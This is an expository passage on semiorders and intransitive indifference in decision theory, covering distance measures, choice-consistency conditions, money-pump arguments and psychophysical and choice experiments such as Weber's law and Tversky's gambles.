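Counting pairs treats all comparisons as equally important. Nishimura and Ok instead look at what a person would choose. For each set of options, they count the options that are unbeaten under only one of the two preference relations being compared. The total over all sets is the top-difference measure.

Suppose a person ranks five options strictly. Reversing the top two gives a top-difference of 16, because it changes the choice from all eight sets that contain both, and replacing one chosen option with another adds 2 each time. Reversing the bottom two gives only 2, because it changes the choice only when no other option is available. The Kemeny–Snell–Bogart metric is 2 in both cases.

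The measure also separates one way to repair 2+1 from the other two. Preferring z to y has a top-difference of 1, because it changes only the choice between those two. Preferring x to z, or becoming indifferent between x and y, has a top-difference of 2, because each changes the choice from that pair and from all three options.

Five weak orders are two changes away from the semiorder on the five cups, with top-differences of 5, 6, 6, 10 and 10. The closest has c4 and c5 on the top level, c2 and c3 below them, and c1 at the bottom. Of the two furthest, one ranks c5 above c4 and the other places c3 level with both, which changes what the person chooses when the best cups are available. For comparison, Nishimura and Ok calculate that the top-difference between two complete preferences over five options can be as high as 70.

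The crowded cups look much closer to a weak order on this basis. With three cups in each group, preferring every middle cup to every bottom cup changes a quarter of all comparisons. But it changes a choice only when the set contains a middle cup and a bottom cup but no top cup, because any top cup beats all the bottom ones. This happens in 49 of the 502 sets with two or more cups, so the weak order and the semiorder lead to the same choices in about 90% of these sets.

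### Indices of irrationality

Carpentiere and colleagues propose an index that measures how far a person's choices are from the nearest rationalizable ones. Choices are rationalizable if a single preference relation explains them all, meaning that the person chooses from every set the options to which no other option in the set is preferred. The relation must be acyclic if the person always chooses something, but it need not be a weak order.

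Anyone who chooses the unbeaten options of a semiorder therefore has an index of zero. In one of the paper's examples, x P z, x P w, z P w and y P w, with y indifferent to x and z. This semiorder contains 2+1, and its index is zero. A person with x P y, y P z and x I z would also have an index of zero, so the index does not show that semiorders are closer to rational preference than other acyclic relations.

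A weighted version takes transitivity into account by multiplying the distance to each rationalizable pattern of choice by a weight, which is lowest for weak orders. In one example, the weights run from 0.6 for weak orders to 1.4 for intransitive relations, and the score of one irrational pattern of choice falls from 16 to 12. But the distance from a semiorder's choices to themselves is zero, so the weighted distance is also zero.

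Ribeiro, in *Comparative Rationality*, uses the stricter standard of a complete and transitive preference. He compares two people directly instead of giving each a score. Alice's choices are at least as rational as Bob's if, in every collection of sets where Alice's choices violate the standard, Bob's do too. Some pairs of people cannot be compared this way.

Under this rule, 2+1 does not always count as more rational than a cycle. Suppose Alice has the preferences x P y, z I x and z I y. She would choose x or z but not y from all three options, and either y or z if offered only those two. Her choices from these two sets are enough to violate the standard.

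Bob chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, and chooses x when offered all three. His choices from the same two sets fit the ranking x, y, z, so they do not violate the standard. But his choice of z over x conflicts with his choice of x from all three, while Alice's choices from {x, z} and {x, y, z} are consistent. So neither person is at least as rational as the other.

Ribeiro finds that no index he knows of fully agrees with his ordering. In data from one choice experiment, existing indices disagreed with at least 20% of the comparisons his ordering could make. A single-number measure of closeness to rationality therefore depends heavily on which violations it counts and how it weights them.

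### The bicycle and the pony

Armstrong's example is a harder case because the options are of different kinds. A child is indifferent between a bicycle and a pony. The child prefers a bicycle with a bell to the same bicycle without one, but is still indifferent between the bicycle with a bell and the pony.

This is the pattern 2+1, and a semiorder can represent it. The plain bicycle could have a utility of 0, the pony 0.6 and the bicycle with a bell 1.2.

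Now suppose someone also adds gears, and the child prefers the bicycle with a bell and gears to the one with only a bell. If the child is still indifferent between the pony and each of the three bicycles, the preferences form 3+1, so no semiorder can represent them. An interval order still could, if the pony had a larger threshold than the bicycles, like the unlabelled cup.

Improving each gift once can also produce preferences that are not a semiorder. The child prefers a bicycle with a bell to a plain bicycle, and a pony with a saddle to a pony without one. If neither improvement settles the choice between a bicycle and a pony, the preferences form 2+2, which is not even an interval order.

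In discussing options that a person cannot compare, Nishimura and Ok give a numerical example that shows how such preferences can arise. Each option has a score on two attributes, and one option is better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. If we read their options as gifts, the pony scores (0, 5), the bicycle (5, 0) and the improved bicycle (6, 1). The improved bicycle is better than the original, but neither is better or worse than the pony. Improving the bicycle again, to (7, 2), produces 3+1. Keeping only the first two bicycles and adding an improved pony that scores (1, 6) produces 2+2.

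The child in these cases easily notices the differences between a bicycle and a pony, but each is better in some ways, and the child may have no exact rate at which to trade one advantage for another. A threshold of discrimination explains indifference between options that seem alike, but a person can also have no preference between unlike options, even after one of them is improved in several obvious ways.

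*Double Threshold Digraphs* (Hamburger, McConnell and colleagues, 2017) measures how far preferences depart from a semiorder, using a model with two thresholds for differences in utility. A difference below the lower threshold never produces a preference, one above the upper threshold always does, and one in between may or may not. The measure is the smallest ratio of the upper threshold to the lower one that fits the preferences. It is 0 for weak orders and 1 for all other semiorders.

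Suppose the bicycle receives k successive improvements, where k is at least 2, and the child prefers each version to the one before but is indifferent between the pony and every version. Together, the improvements raise utility by at least k times the lower threshold. The pony must be within the upper threshold of both the first bicycle and the last, so the total rise is at most twice the upper threshold. The ratio of the upper threshold to the lower is therefore at least k/2. This minimum is 5 for ten improvements and grows without limit as k increases.

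However, the ratio does not distinguish the smallest departures from a semiorder, 3+1 and 2+2, from semiorders themselves. It is 1 for both because the model allows either preference or indifference when a difference exactly equals a threshold.

The same preferences look less extreme when we count comparisons. Ranking the pony equal to one of the bicycles, and above or below each of the others, changes k comparisons. With ten improvements, that is 10 of the 66 pairs.

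A separate threshold for each pair of options would allow all of these preferences, but it would exclude only cycles, so it explains little. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, instead describe a person's preferences with two relations. One contains only the comparisons the person finds easy, and it is transitive but may be incomplete. The other contains the person's choices from every pair, including the hard ones, and it is complete but may not be transitive.

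The two relations must be consistent. If the child would choose the pony over the bicycle with a bell, and the bell is an obvious improvement, then the child must also be willing to choose the pony over the plain bicycle. The child can still be indifferent between the pony and any number of improved bicycles, because choosing between a bicycle and a pony is still hard.

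## Choosing with a semiorder

When a menu has more than two options, a person may still choose any option as long as they prefer no other option on the menu to it. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) calls these options undominated. With a unit representation, their utility is within 1 of the highest on the menu.

The pattern 2+1 has x P z, x I y and y I z. The utilities could be 1.2 for x, 0.6 for y and 0 for z.

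| Menu | Options the person may choose |
|---|---|
| {x, y} | x, y |
| {y, z} | y, z |
| {x, z} | x |
| {x, y, z} | x, y |

The person may choose z when only y and z are available. Once x is added, they may still choose y but can no longer choose z, even though they remain indifferent between y and z.

### Which consistency conditions survive

Decision theorists test choices with conditions that link one menu to another. In this table, "chooses" means "may choose".

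| Condition | Requirement | Holds for every semiorder? |
|---|---|---|
| contraction (Sen's alpha) | if the person chooses an option from a menu, they also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it | yes |
| expansion (Sen's gamma) | if the person chooses an option from each of two menus, they also choose it from the two combined | yes |
| path independence | choosing from two menus separately, and then from the options chosen, gives the same result as choosing from the two combined | yes |
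| Sen's property beta | if the person chooses two options from a menu, then on any larger menu they choose both or neither | no |
| weak axiom of revealed preference | if the person chooses a from a menu that contains b, they also choose a from any menu that contains it and from which they choose b | no |

Contraction holds because removing options cannot create a new rival. Expansion holds because any rival on the combined menu was already on one of the two original menus.

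Path independence, which Charles Plott introduced in 1973, also requires strict preference to be transitive. Suppose a menu contains an option better than z. If another option beats that one, we move to it, and so on until we reach an option that nothing beats. By transitivity, this last option also beats z. The unbeaten options are therefore enough to eliminate all the others, so discarding the others early doesn't change the final choice.

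Property beta fails in the example because the person chooses both y and z from {y, z}, but only y from the larger menu. The weak axiom fails on the same two menus. *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* (2017) notes that the weak axiom is equivalent to contraction and beta together. Every semiorder that is not a weak order contains 2+1, so it violates both beta and the weak axiom.

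These failures can occur without confusion. Frick (2016), in *Monotone threshold representations*, describes a consumer who ignores price differences of less than 10 cents between equally attractive candy bars. Offered bars at $0.99 and $0.95, the consumer may take either. If a bar at $0.87 is added, the consumer will no longer take the $0.99 bar, which costs 12 cents more, but may still take the $0.95 bar, which costs 8 cents more. The consumer can use the new bar to distinguish between two bars that seemed equally good.

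Path independence applies only when the person keeps every acceptable option at each stage, which matters for the money pump below. Someone who has to keep exactly one option might choose y from x and y, then z from y and z, and end up with z although x was available at the start. An observer who took each choice for a strict preference could see a cycle, because the same person would choose x over z.

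### Recognising a semiorder from choices

Suppose we know which options a person may choose from every menu, but not their preferences. According to *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022), Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that contraction and expansion both hold exactly when some acyclic preference explains the choices. In 1976 Thomas Schwartz added a third condition that makes strict preference transitive. This condition and contraction are equivalent to path independence, a result that *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) attributes to Aizerman and Malishevski. Path independence and expansion therefore identify transitive strict preferences. To identify weak orders, the conditions are contraction and beta.

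Semiorders lie between the two. Jamison and Lau found conditions on demand that hold exactly when the preferences it reveals are a semiorder, and Fishburn gave another treatment in 1975. When we can observe every menu from a finite set, any exact test must accept the same choices. We can build one by adding two requirements to path independence and expansion:

1. If the person chooses a and rejects b from one menu, they never choose b and reject a from another.
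2. If the person chooses a and rejects b from one menu, then adding b to a menu that contains a never rules out an option they could choose before.

The first requirement expresses the Ferrers condition. If the person chooses a and rejects b, an option on the menu beats b but not a. The reverse choice requires an option that beats a but not b, and under the Ferrers condition these two options cannot both exist.

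The second requirement expresses semitransitivity. Suppose again that some z beats b but not a. If adding b to a menu that contains a rules out v, then b beats v and a does not. We would then have z P b and b P v but neither z P a nor a P v, which violates semitransitivity. Both arguments also work in reverse, so a transitive strict preference that meets the two requirements is a semiorder.

The earlier drinks show how each requirement can fail. Suppose someone prefers a large coffee to a small one and a large tea to a small one, but has no preference between any coffee and any tea. Offered a small coffee, a small tea and a large coffee, they reject the small coffee and accept the small tea. If a large tea replaces the large coffee, they reject the small tea and accept the small coffee. With the unlabelled cup w, the person chooses w and rejects c3 from {c5, c3, w}, yet adding c3 to {w, c1}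 rules out c1.

Frick combines the same two kinds of evidence into one relation. Option *a* ranks above *b* if the person chooses *a* and rejects *b* from some menu, or if adding *a* to a menu containing *b* rules out an option that was acceptable before. Frick proves that choices come from a constant threshold exactly when they satisfy contraction and this relation has no cycles.

For a semiorder, the relation is the strict part of the trace, which ranks options by their wins and losses. In the example, y ranks above z because the person chooses y and rejects z from {x, y, z}. x ranks above y because adding x to {y, z} rules out z. Choices from larger menus therefore reveal the ranking x, y, z, only part of which would be revealed by choices from pairs alone.

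### Satisficing

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often "satisfice", meaning that they accept an option that is good enough without looking for the best. Van Rooij derives semiorders from this idea. He starts with judgements of "good" and "bad", which depend on the menu, and defines "better than" in terms of them.

Contraction can be too strong a requirement for such judgements. If x and y are both good when a poor option z is also available, contraction requires both to be good when z is removed. But we may want to call only x good when the choice is just between x and y. Van Rooij follows Christopher Tyson in not requiring contraction for satisficing.

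He uses two choice functions, one for good options and one for bad, and allows some options to be neither. The person prefers x to y when x is good and y is bad on the menu {x, y}. Four conditions make this preference a semiorder:

- No option is both good and bad on the same menu.
- If x falls in a higher category than y on one menu, y never falls in a higher category than x on another.
- If a menu has no good option alongside a bad one, neither does any smaller menu drawn from it.
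- If a menu has no good option alongside a bad one, no two of its options become good and bad respectively on a larger menu.

Conversely, every semiorder can produce such judgements. When a menu contains a preference, we call the options at the top of its trace good and those at the bottom bad. On {x, y, z}, x is good, z is bad and y is neither. On {x, y} there is no preference, so neither option gets a label.

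The middle category allows indifference to be non-transitive. If every option must be good or bad, van Rooij's conditions produce a weak order. In a second derivation, he uses a single choice function but does not count a pair of indifferent options as a proper menu.

### Thresholds that depend on the menu

Frick keeps the threshold but lets it grow as the menu gets longer. Frick wants to capture choice overload, the finding that people choose less accurately from long lists. In one experiment Frick cites, subjects picked the option closest to their stated ideal 34% of the time when choosing from 15 options and 23% when choosing from 25.

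Suppose three options have utilities of 4, 2 and 1, and the threshold is 1 for a pair and 2 for all three. The person chooses only the best option when comparing it with the second, because the difference of 2 exceeds the threshold of 1. From the full menu, the person may choose either of these two, because their difference no longer exceeds the threshold. The second option is therefore acceptable on the larger menu but not on the smaller one, which violates contraction, so no semiorder can produce these choices.

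Frick calls the condition for such choices Occasional Optimality. It is equivalent to saying that the relation built from the two kinds of evidence has no cycles. Adding other conditions gives more familiar models:

| Conditions | Model |
|---|---|
| Occasional Optimality | the threshold may rise as options are added |
| with contraction | constant threshold, a semiorder |
| with beta | Tyson's model of satisficing |
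| with both | weak order |

This version of beta is slightly stronger than Sen's, but the two are equivalent when contraction holds. In Tyson's model, a person's preferences on any one menu form a weak order, which becomes coarser as the menu grows. Contraction and beta therefore distinguish two departures from the standard model. A semiorder describes someone whose ability to discriminate is limited but the same on every menu, while in Tyson's model that ability declines as the menu gets longer.

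### A money pump against indifference

The usual money pump exploits a cycle of strict preferences, which a semiorder cannot contain. A modified version uses indifference for two of the three trades. The person starts with x, swaps it for y, swaps y for z, and then pays to get x back. The argument has six premises:

1. The person is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, but prefers x to z.
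2. They accept any swap between options they are indifferent between.
3. A strict preference is worth paying for, so for some small sum they prefer x with that sum deducted to z.
4. They judge each trade on its own.
5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
6. If preferences force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational, however unlikely the situation.

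The first four premises imply that the person makes all three trades, and the last two imply that the resulting loss is a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson defends versions of the last two in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He requires the person to know all the offers in advance, since someone can lose to a better-informed trader without being irrational.

A semiorder limits the payment in the third premise. Let x⁻ be x with the payment deducted. If the person preferred x to x⁻ and x⁻ to z, semitransitivity would give x P y or y P z, either of which contradicts the first premise. So if they prefer x⁻ to z, the payment must be too small for them to prefer x to x⁻. With utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 for x, y and z, they will pay less than 0.2 to return from z to x, which is below the threshold of 1.

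The losses can still add up. Suppose each round costs the person 0.1 and lowers the utility of whatever they hold by the same amount. The differences between x, y and z stay the same, so the pump can run again. After eleven rounds the person has lost 1.1 and clearly prefers their original position. Even without any payment, the first two swaps harm the person by leaving them with z instead of x.

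### Must an indifferent person swap?

The second premise is the weakest. Indifference between x and y permits a person to swap them but does not require it. The person may therefore take y and stop trading, in which case the exploiter earns nothing.

The exploiter also cannot profit by paying the person to make the swaps. To make the person prefer y to x, the exploiter would have to raise the utility of y from 0.6 to more than 2.2, which costs over 1.6. The swap from y to z also costs over 1.6, and the last trade brings in less than 0.2.

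Gustafsson accepts that indifferent swaps are not compulsory and tries to make his argument without them. His example resembles Luce's cups of coffee, with one, two and three lumps of sugar. He has two ways of turning the person's preferences into a strict cycle, which he can then attack.

One way uses slightly worse versions of the options, which he calls sourings. It assumes that if a person is indifferent between two options, making one of them worse is enough to make them prefer the other. With a minus sign for a worse version, the steps are:

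1. Since x P z, there is an x⁻ with x P x⁻ and x⁻ P z.
2. Since y I x, the person prefers y to x⁻.
3. There is then a y⁻ with y P y⁻ and y⁻ P x⁻.
4. Since z I y, the person prefers z to y⁻.
5. So x⁻ P z, z P y⁻ and y⁻ P x⁻, which is a cycle.

A person with a single threshold for everything can reject the first step, because semitransitivity excludes it. The steps work against someone who notices every cent but not every grain of sugar. Their preferences over coffee and money together are not a semiorder, because they contain a cycle like those in Schumm's ornament example. Whether the steps work therefore depends on whether the threshold applies to the total or to each attribute separately.

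Gustafsson recognises that the tie-breaking assumption is a special case of transitivity, so using it may beg the question. He answers that if a person stays indifferent between two options when one is made slightly worse, a different pump can exploit them. That pump needs two options a and b, with worse versions a⁻ and b⁻, such that a P a⁻ and b P b⁻, but the person has no preference between a and b⁻ or between b and a⁻. The Ferrers condition rules this out, so his answer does not apply to interval orders, and therefore not to semiorders.

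### The argument from dominance

Gustafsson's other way uses gambles. Three events, exactly one of which will happen, determine what the person receives:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | x | z | y |
| G2 | z | y | x |
| G3 | y | x | z |

He assumes a dominance principle, under which a person should prefer a gamble that is at least as good as another in every event and better in one that could happen. G1 beats G2 because x P z in event 1 and the person is indifferent between the two gambles' outcomes in the other events. Likewise, G2 beats G3 because of event 3, and G3 beats G1 because of event 2. These strict preferences form a cycle.

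Gustafsson exploits it with a pump that works even when the person looks ahead. The person owns G1 and gets up to three offers. The first is to pay a small sum to keep G1 and end the trading. If they decline, they can swap G1 for G2, and if they decline again, they can swap G1 for G3. They would accept the last offer, so at the second they would be choosing between G2 and G3, and would take G2. At the first offer they are therefore choosing between G1 minus the payment and G2, and they pay. They could have kept G1 for free by declining all three offers.

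Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, explain why this kind of pump is stronger than older ones. Older pumps assumed that the person would keep trusting their own rationality even after an irrational choice. This kind doesn't need that assumption, because looking ahead always leads to a choice that ends the trading.

The dominance principle is much harder to reject than the tie-breaking assumption, but a person with a threshold has a reason to reject it. If the events are equally likely, all three gambles offer a one-in-three chance of each of x, y and z, so each has an expected utility of 0.6. A person who applies the threshold to expected utility is indifferent among them, so the preferences no longer form a cycle. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, finds it implausible that one act should dominate another that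 offers the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and concludes that the dominance principle needs modifying when preferences are not transitive.

In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, a response to a 2010 version of the argument, Mongin (2012) accepts the principle but questions how widely Gustafsson can apply it. The person, not the exploiter, assigns the probabilities. If the person thinks one of the events cannot happen, one of the three preferences between gambles disappears, and so does the cycle.

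Mongin's deeper objection is that preferences can depend on the event. For example, a climber will be in excellent, mediocre or fair condition next year, and can choose among three mountains of different heights. The climber would find all three climbs equally dull in excellent condition and equally horrendous in mediocre condition. In fair condition, the climber prefers the highest mountain to the lowest but is indifferent between each of these and the middle one. Because this is the only strict preference across all the events, dominance produces only one strict preference among the gambles, which is not enough for a cycle.

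As Mongin says, this limits the argument but does not refute it. Someone who accepts the dominance principle and whose tastes do not depend on the events still faces the cycle.

### Following a plan or refusing to trade

Another reply is that a sensible person would see where the trades lead. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response and answers it with a modified pump that also relies on dominance. But foresight works well for someone with the original indifferences. If they own x and get the offers of Gustafsson's pump, with z in place of G2 and y in place of G3, the last offer leaves them with x or y. They prefer x to z and are indifferent between y and z, so they can safely decline z at the second offer. Gustafsson agrees that they should also refuse to pay at the first offer.

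A person can also adopt a plan, such as never accepting an option that is worse than one they have given up. After swapping x for y, they would then refuse z. Gustafsson objects to such plans because he thinks a choice should depend only on what is still available. Once x is gone, it should not matter that the person used to own it.

This objection is more damaging to someone with cyclic preferences, who would have to refuse a trade they strictly prefer to keep to the plan. Someone whose preferences form a semiorder is indifferent between y and z, so they can refuse z without going against any preference.

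A person can even avoid z without looking back, by using the trace to break ties. If they hold y and are offered z, they can compare both with x, whether or not x is available. They prefer x to z but not to y, so y ranks higher in the trace and they keep it. Gustafsson uses similar indirect comparisons elsewhere to explain how someone could distinguish two cups that taste the same.

A defender of weak orders might say that this concedes their point, since someone who always breaks ties by the trace acts as if their indifferences were transitive. But to break ties this way, a person must know how the tied options compare with other options. Someone who tastes only two neighbouring cups in Luce's row of 401 doesn't know this.

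### Baumann's defence of intransitive preference

Baumann argues that even cycles of strict preference can be rational. His example is Fred, who wants lunch. A slice of pizza costs $2, a plate of spaghetti $4 and a saltimbocca $6. Fred hardly cares about a difference of $2, so he prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. But a difference of $4 matters to him, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

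Baumann represents this by adding up differences in taste and money. Each $2 step gains 0.3 in taste and loses 0.001 in money. Going from the saltimbocca back to the pizza loses 0.6 in taste but gains 0.799 in money. All three totals are positive, so each trade looks like an improvement. Since Fred arrives at the cycle by weighing two ordinary concerns, Baumann thinks calling him irrational simply assumes that preferences must be transitive.

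Baumann also connects cycles to intransitive indifference. Suppose someone receives one cent for each grain of sugar in their coffee. They cannot taste the difference one grain makes, so they always prefer one more grain and one more cent. Yet they would rather have one grain and one cent than 10,000 grains and $100. He argues that if intransitive indifference is acceptable, this cycle should be too.

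A semiorder lets us accept the first without the second. If the person applies one threshold to the whole package of coffee and money, an extra grain and an extra cent make too little difference for a preference, so there is no cycle. Baumann's example suggests that people may not use a single threshold when one of the attributes is as easy to count as money.

Baumann has four replies to the money pump:

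- A rational person would refuse the deal on seeing where it leads, and if they could not have foreseen it, they were merely unlucky.
- The argument assumes that people can always avoid intransitive preferences, which is the point in dispute.
- A similar pump works against intransitive indifference, which many people accept anyway.
- At most, the pump shows that some irrationality is blameless and unavoidable.

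The first reply is less convincing for Fred than for someone with a semiorder. To escape Gustafsson's pump with foresight, Fred must refuse the first offer and also later trades that he strictly prefers. The third reply has some force against critics who accept intransitive indifference but regard the money pump as decisive against cyclic preferences, though it has none against Gustafsson, who rejects both intransitive indifference and cyclic preferences.

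A weaker defence than this is enough for semiorders. Baumann still requires strict preference to be transitive when only one criterion matters, and a semiorder meets that requirement. He also worries that intransitive indifference prevents us from assigning fixed numbers to options, but we can assign them in a semiorder by using a threshold.

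## Just-noticeable differences: the model and the experiments

A finite set of preferences cannot show whether a person's threshold is constant or changes along the scale. Experimenters in psychophysics can find out because they compare people's answers with quantities they have measured, such as weights in grams.

### Weber's law

In the early 1830s the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that, for stimuli of moderate strength, the just-noticeable difference is a constant fraction of the stimulus. If the fraction for weights is 2%, a weight must exceed 102 grams to feel heavier than 100 grams, and 1,020 grams to feel heavier than 1,000 grams.

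The threshold in grams therefore grows with the weight. A logarithmic scale makes it constant. Suppose x feels heavier than y exactly when x > (1 + k)y, where k is the fraction. Taking logarithms gives

ln x − ln y > ln(1 + k).

The right side is the same for every pair, so dividing by it gives a unit representation, u(x) = ln x / ln(1 + k). Fechner, who named Weber's law, derived a logarithmic scale of sensation from it.

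With k = 2%, three weights of 100, 101.5 and 103 grams compare as follows:

| Weights compared | Ratio | Difference in u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101.5 g and 100 g | 1.0150 | 0.75 | no difference noticed |
| 103 g and 101.5 g | 1.0148 | 0.74 | no difference noticed |
| 103 g and 100 g | 1.0300 | 1.49 | 103 g feels heavier |

This is the 2+1 pattern, with "feels heavier than" in place of "preferred to". Weights of 1,000, 1,015 and 1,030 grams have the same ratios and so give the same pattern.

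Judgements of weight can form a semiorder even if Weber's law is false, as long as increasing the comparison weight never reduces how heavy another weight must be to be judged heavier than it. Weber's law also specifies the scale on which the threshold is constant.

More basically, there may be no threshold at all. In the 1880s Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had volunteers compare weights in random order and concluded that no difference is too small to affect the answers. On this view, a smaller difference only makes the right answer less likely.

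### From variable answers to a fixed threshold

People who compare the same two options many times often give different answers. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes a standard model in which the probability of choosing x over y is

p(x, y) = F(u(x) − u(y)),

where F is an increasing function and equal utilities give 50%. In a model that Luce published in 1959, F is the logistic curve, F(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). An older model by L. L. Thurstone uses the normal distribution.

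This formula has no threshold, but we can introduce one by counting x as preferred to y only when p(x, y) is above 75%. Because F is increasing, this happens exactly when the utility difference is larger than the d for which F(d) = 0.75. For the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = 3/4 gives e^(−d) = 1/3, so d = ln 3, or about 1.10. The preferences are therefore a semiorder with a threshold of ln 3.

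A cut-off of 75% is halfway between guessing and certainty, but other cut-offs work just as well. With a cut-off of c, the threshold is ln(c/(1 − c)). If we use the original utilities of the five cups, which were 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.5, the person chooses the better of two neighbouring cups about 65% of the time and chooses c5 over c1 92% of the time. Each cut-off gives a different semiorder:

| Cut-off | Threshold | Strict preferences |
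|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | all ten pairs, a weak order |
| 75% | 1.10 | the six pairs at least two places apart |
| 80% | 1.39 | the three pairs at least three places apart |
| 90% | 2.20 | only c5 over c1 |

The obvious objection is that the 75% cut-off is arbitrary, since nothing changes in the person at that point. Someone who chooses x over y 76% of the time counts as preferring x, and someone who does so 74% of the time does not, although an experimenter could hardly tell them apart. Even with 100 choices per pair, the standard error of each percentage is more than four percentage points.

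This is a good reason not to conclude much from any one of these semiorders. It is a weaker objection to the whole family, because the semiorders never contradict one another. Raising the cut-off only removes preferences, and the preference between two options disappears when the cut-off reaches the choice probability for that pair. The semiorders for all the cut-offs together therefore contain the same information as the probabilities.

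### Pairs that are hard to compare

The derivation assumes that the probability depends only on the difference in utility. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, discusses evidence that it also depends on how easy the options are to compare. Tversky and Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area but differed in shape. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67% when its shape was different.

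He and Natenzon study a model that allows for this by dividing the utility difference by a distance, which is larger for options that differ more:

p(x, y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

In this model, applying a cut-off to the choice probabilities may not produce a semiorder. Suppose rectangles A, B and C have the same shape and utilities of 3, 1.5 and 0, while D has a different shape and a utility of 1.5. Let the distance be 1 between rectangles of the same shape and 3 otherwise. With the logistic curve, a person chooses A over B and B over C 82% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. But they choose A over D, and D over C, only 62% of the time, and B over D half the time. With a cut-off of 75%, A, B and C form a chain, and the person is indifferent between D and each of them. This is the 3+1 pattern, which a semiorder cannot contain.

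We can state what a semiorder needs in terms of the probabilities alone. Suppose a person chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. Three conditions limit how often they choose x over z:

| Condition | x over z | What a cut-off of 50% or more gives |
|---|---|---|
| weak transitivity | at least 50% | possibly a preference that is not transitive |
| moderate transitivity | more than 60% | a strict partial order |
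| strong transitivity | at least 80% | a semiorder |

Moderate transitivity is enough for a strict partial order because, if the first two probabilities are above the cut-off, so is the third. Strong transitivity also implies that if a person chooses x over y at least half the time, x does at least as well as y against every other option. A preference therefore still holds if we replace the better option with a higher-ranked one or the worse option with a lower-ranked one, which implies the semiorder axioms.

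He and Natenzon cite a review that found that strong transitivity often fails, while the other two conditions usually hold. This suggests that strict partial orders describe choices better than semiorders when options differ in kind, as the bicycle and the pony did.

However, much of this evidence pools the answers of many people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how misleading that can be, using an experiment on snacks. Subjects as a group chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 84%. But the same figures arise if everyone has a fixed ranking and never wavers:

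| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si tested this explanation on the snack data and on an experiment about how similar images look. In both, differences between people explained the failures of strong transitivity well, without assuming that some pairs are harder to compare than others. So we can learn little from a failure in pooled data about whether one person's preferences form a semiorder, and we need many choices from the same person to find out.

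### Lexicographic semiorders

The best-known experiments of this kind tested a different rule, the lexicographic semiorder. A person following this rule compares the options on one attribute at a time, starting with the most important. If the options differ by more than a threshold on that attribute, the person chooses the one that is better on it. Otherwise, the person moves on to the next attribute.

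Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer ignores differences in IQ of up to 3 points and then chooses the more experienced applicant. Suppose there are three applicants:

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of experience, but prefers Z to X because Z's IQ score is 6 points higher. These preferences form a cycle, so a lexicographic semiorder need not be a semiorder, although the IQ comparisons alone are a semiorder.

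Tversky also proved a more general result about people who compare options attribute by attribute, apply some function to each difference, and add up the results. If there are three or more attributes, their preferences are sure to be transitive only when every function is linear. A threshold that turns small differences into zero, as in Schumm's boxes of ornaments, is an extreme departure from linearity.

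A cycle leaves no unbeaten option, so the rule must be extended to explain choices from larger menus. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, let the person eliminate options one attribute at a time. When X, Y and Z all apply, the employer first rejects X, whose IQ is more than 3 points below Z's, and then picks Y over Z for experience. But when only X and Y apply, the employer picks X. Choosing Y from the larger menu but not the smaller one violates contraction, which every semiorder satisfies.

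### Tversky's gambles

To look for such cycles, Tversky designed five gambles in which the prize falls as the chance of winning rises:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and take e.

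He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices tended this way. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. They had to choose one gamble each time, even if they were indifferent.

Six of the eight students violated weak transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. His significance tests rejected weak transitivity for five students and the lexicographic semiorder for one. When asked afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

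The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85%. If we take these figures at face value, no cut-off from 50% up to 85% produces a semiorder. The student chose d over a only 55% of the time, so at cut-offs of 55% or more, the student prefers d to e and e to a, but not d to a. At lower cut-offs, the student prefers a to b, b to d and d to a, which is a cycle, because the student chose b over d 65% of the time.

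The spacing of the gambles affected how many students showed a cycle. Tversky tested 36 other students on the original set and two variations. Thirteen met his criterion for a cycle with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, as we would expect if the larger steps were easier to notice. Eight met it when he reduced the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10.

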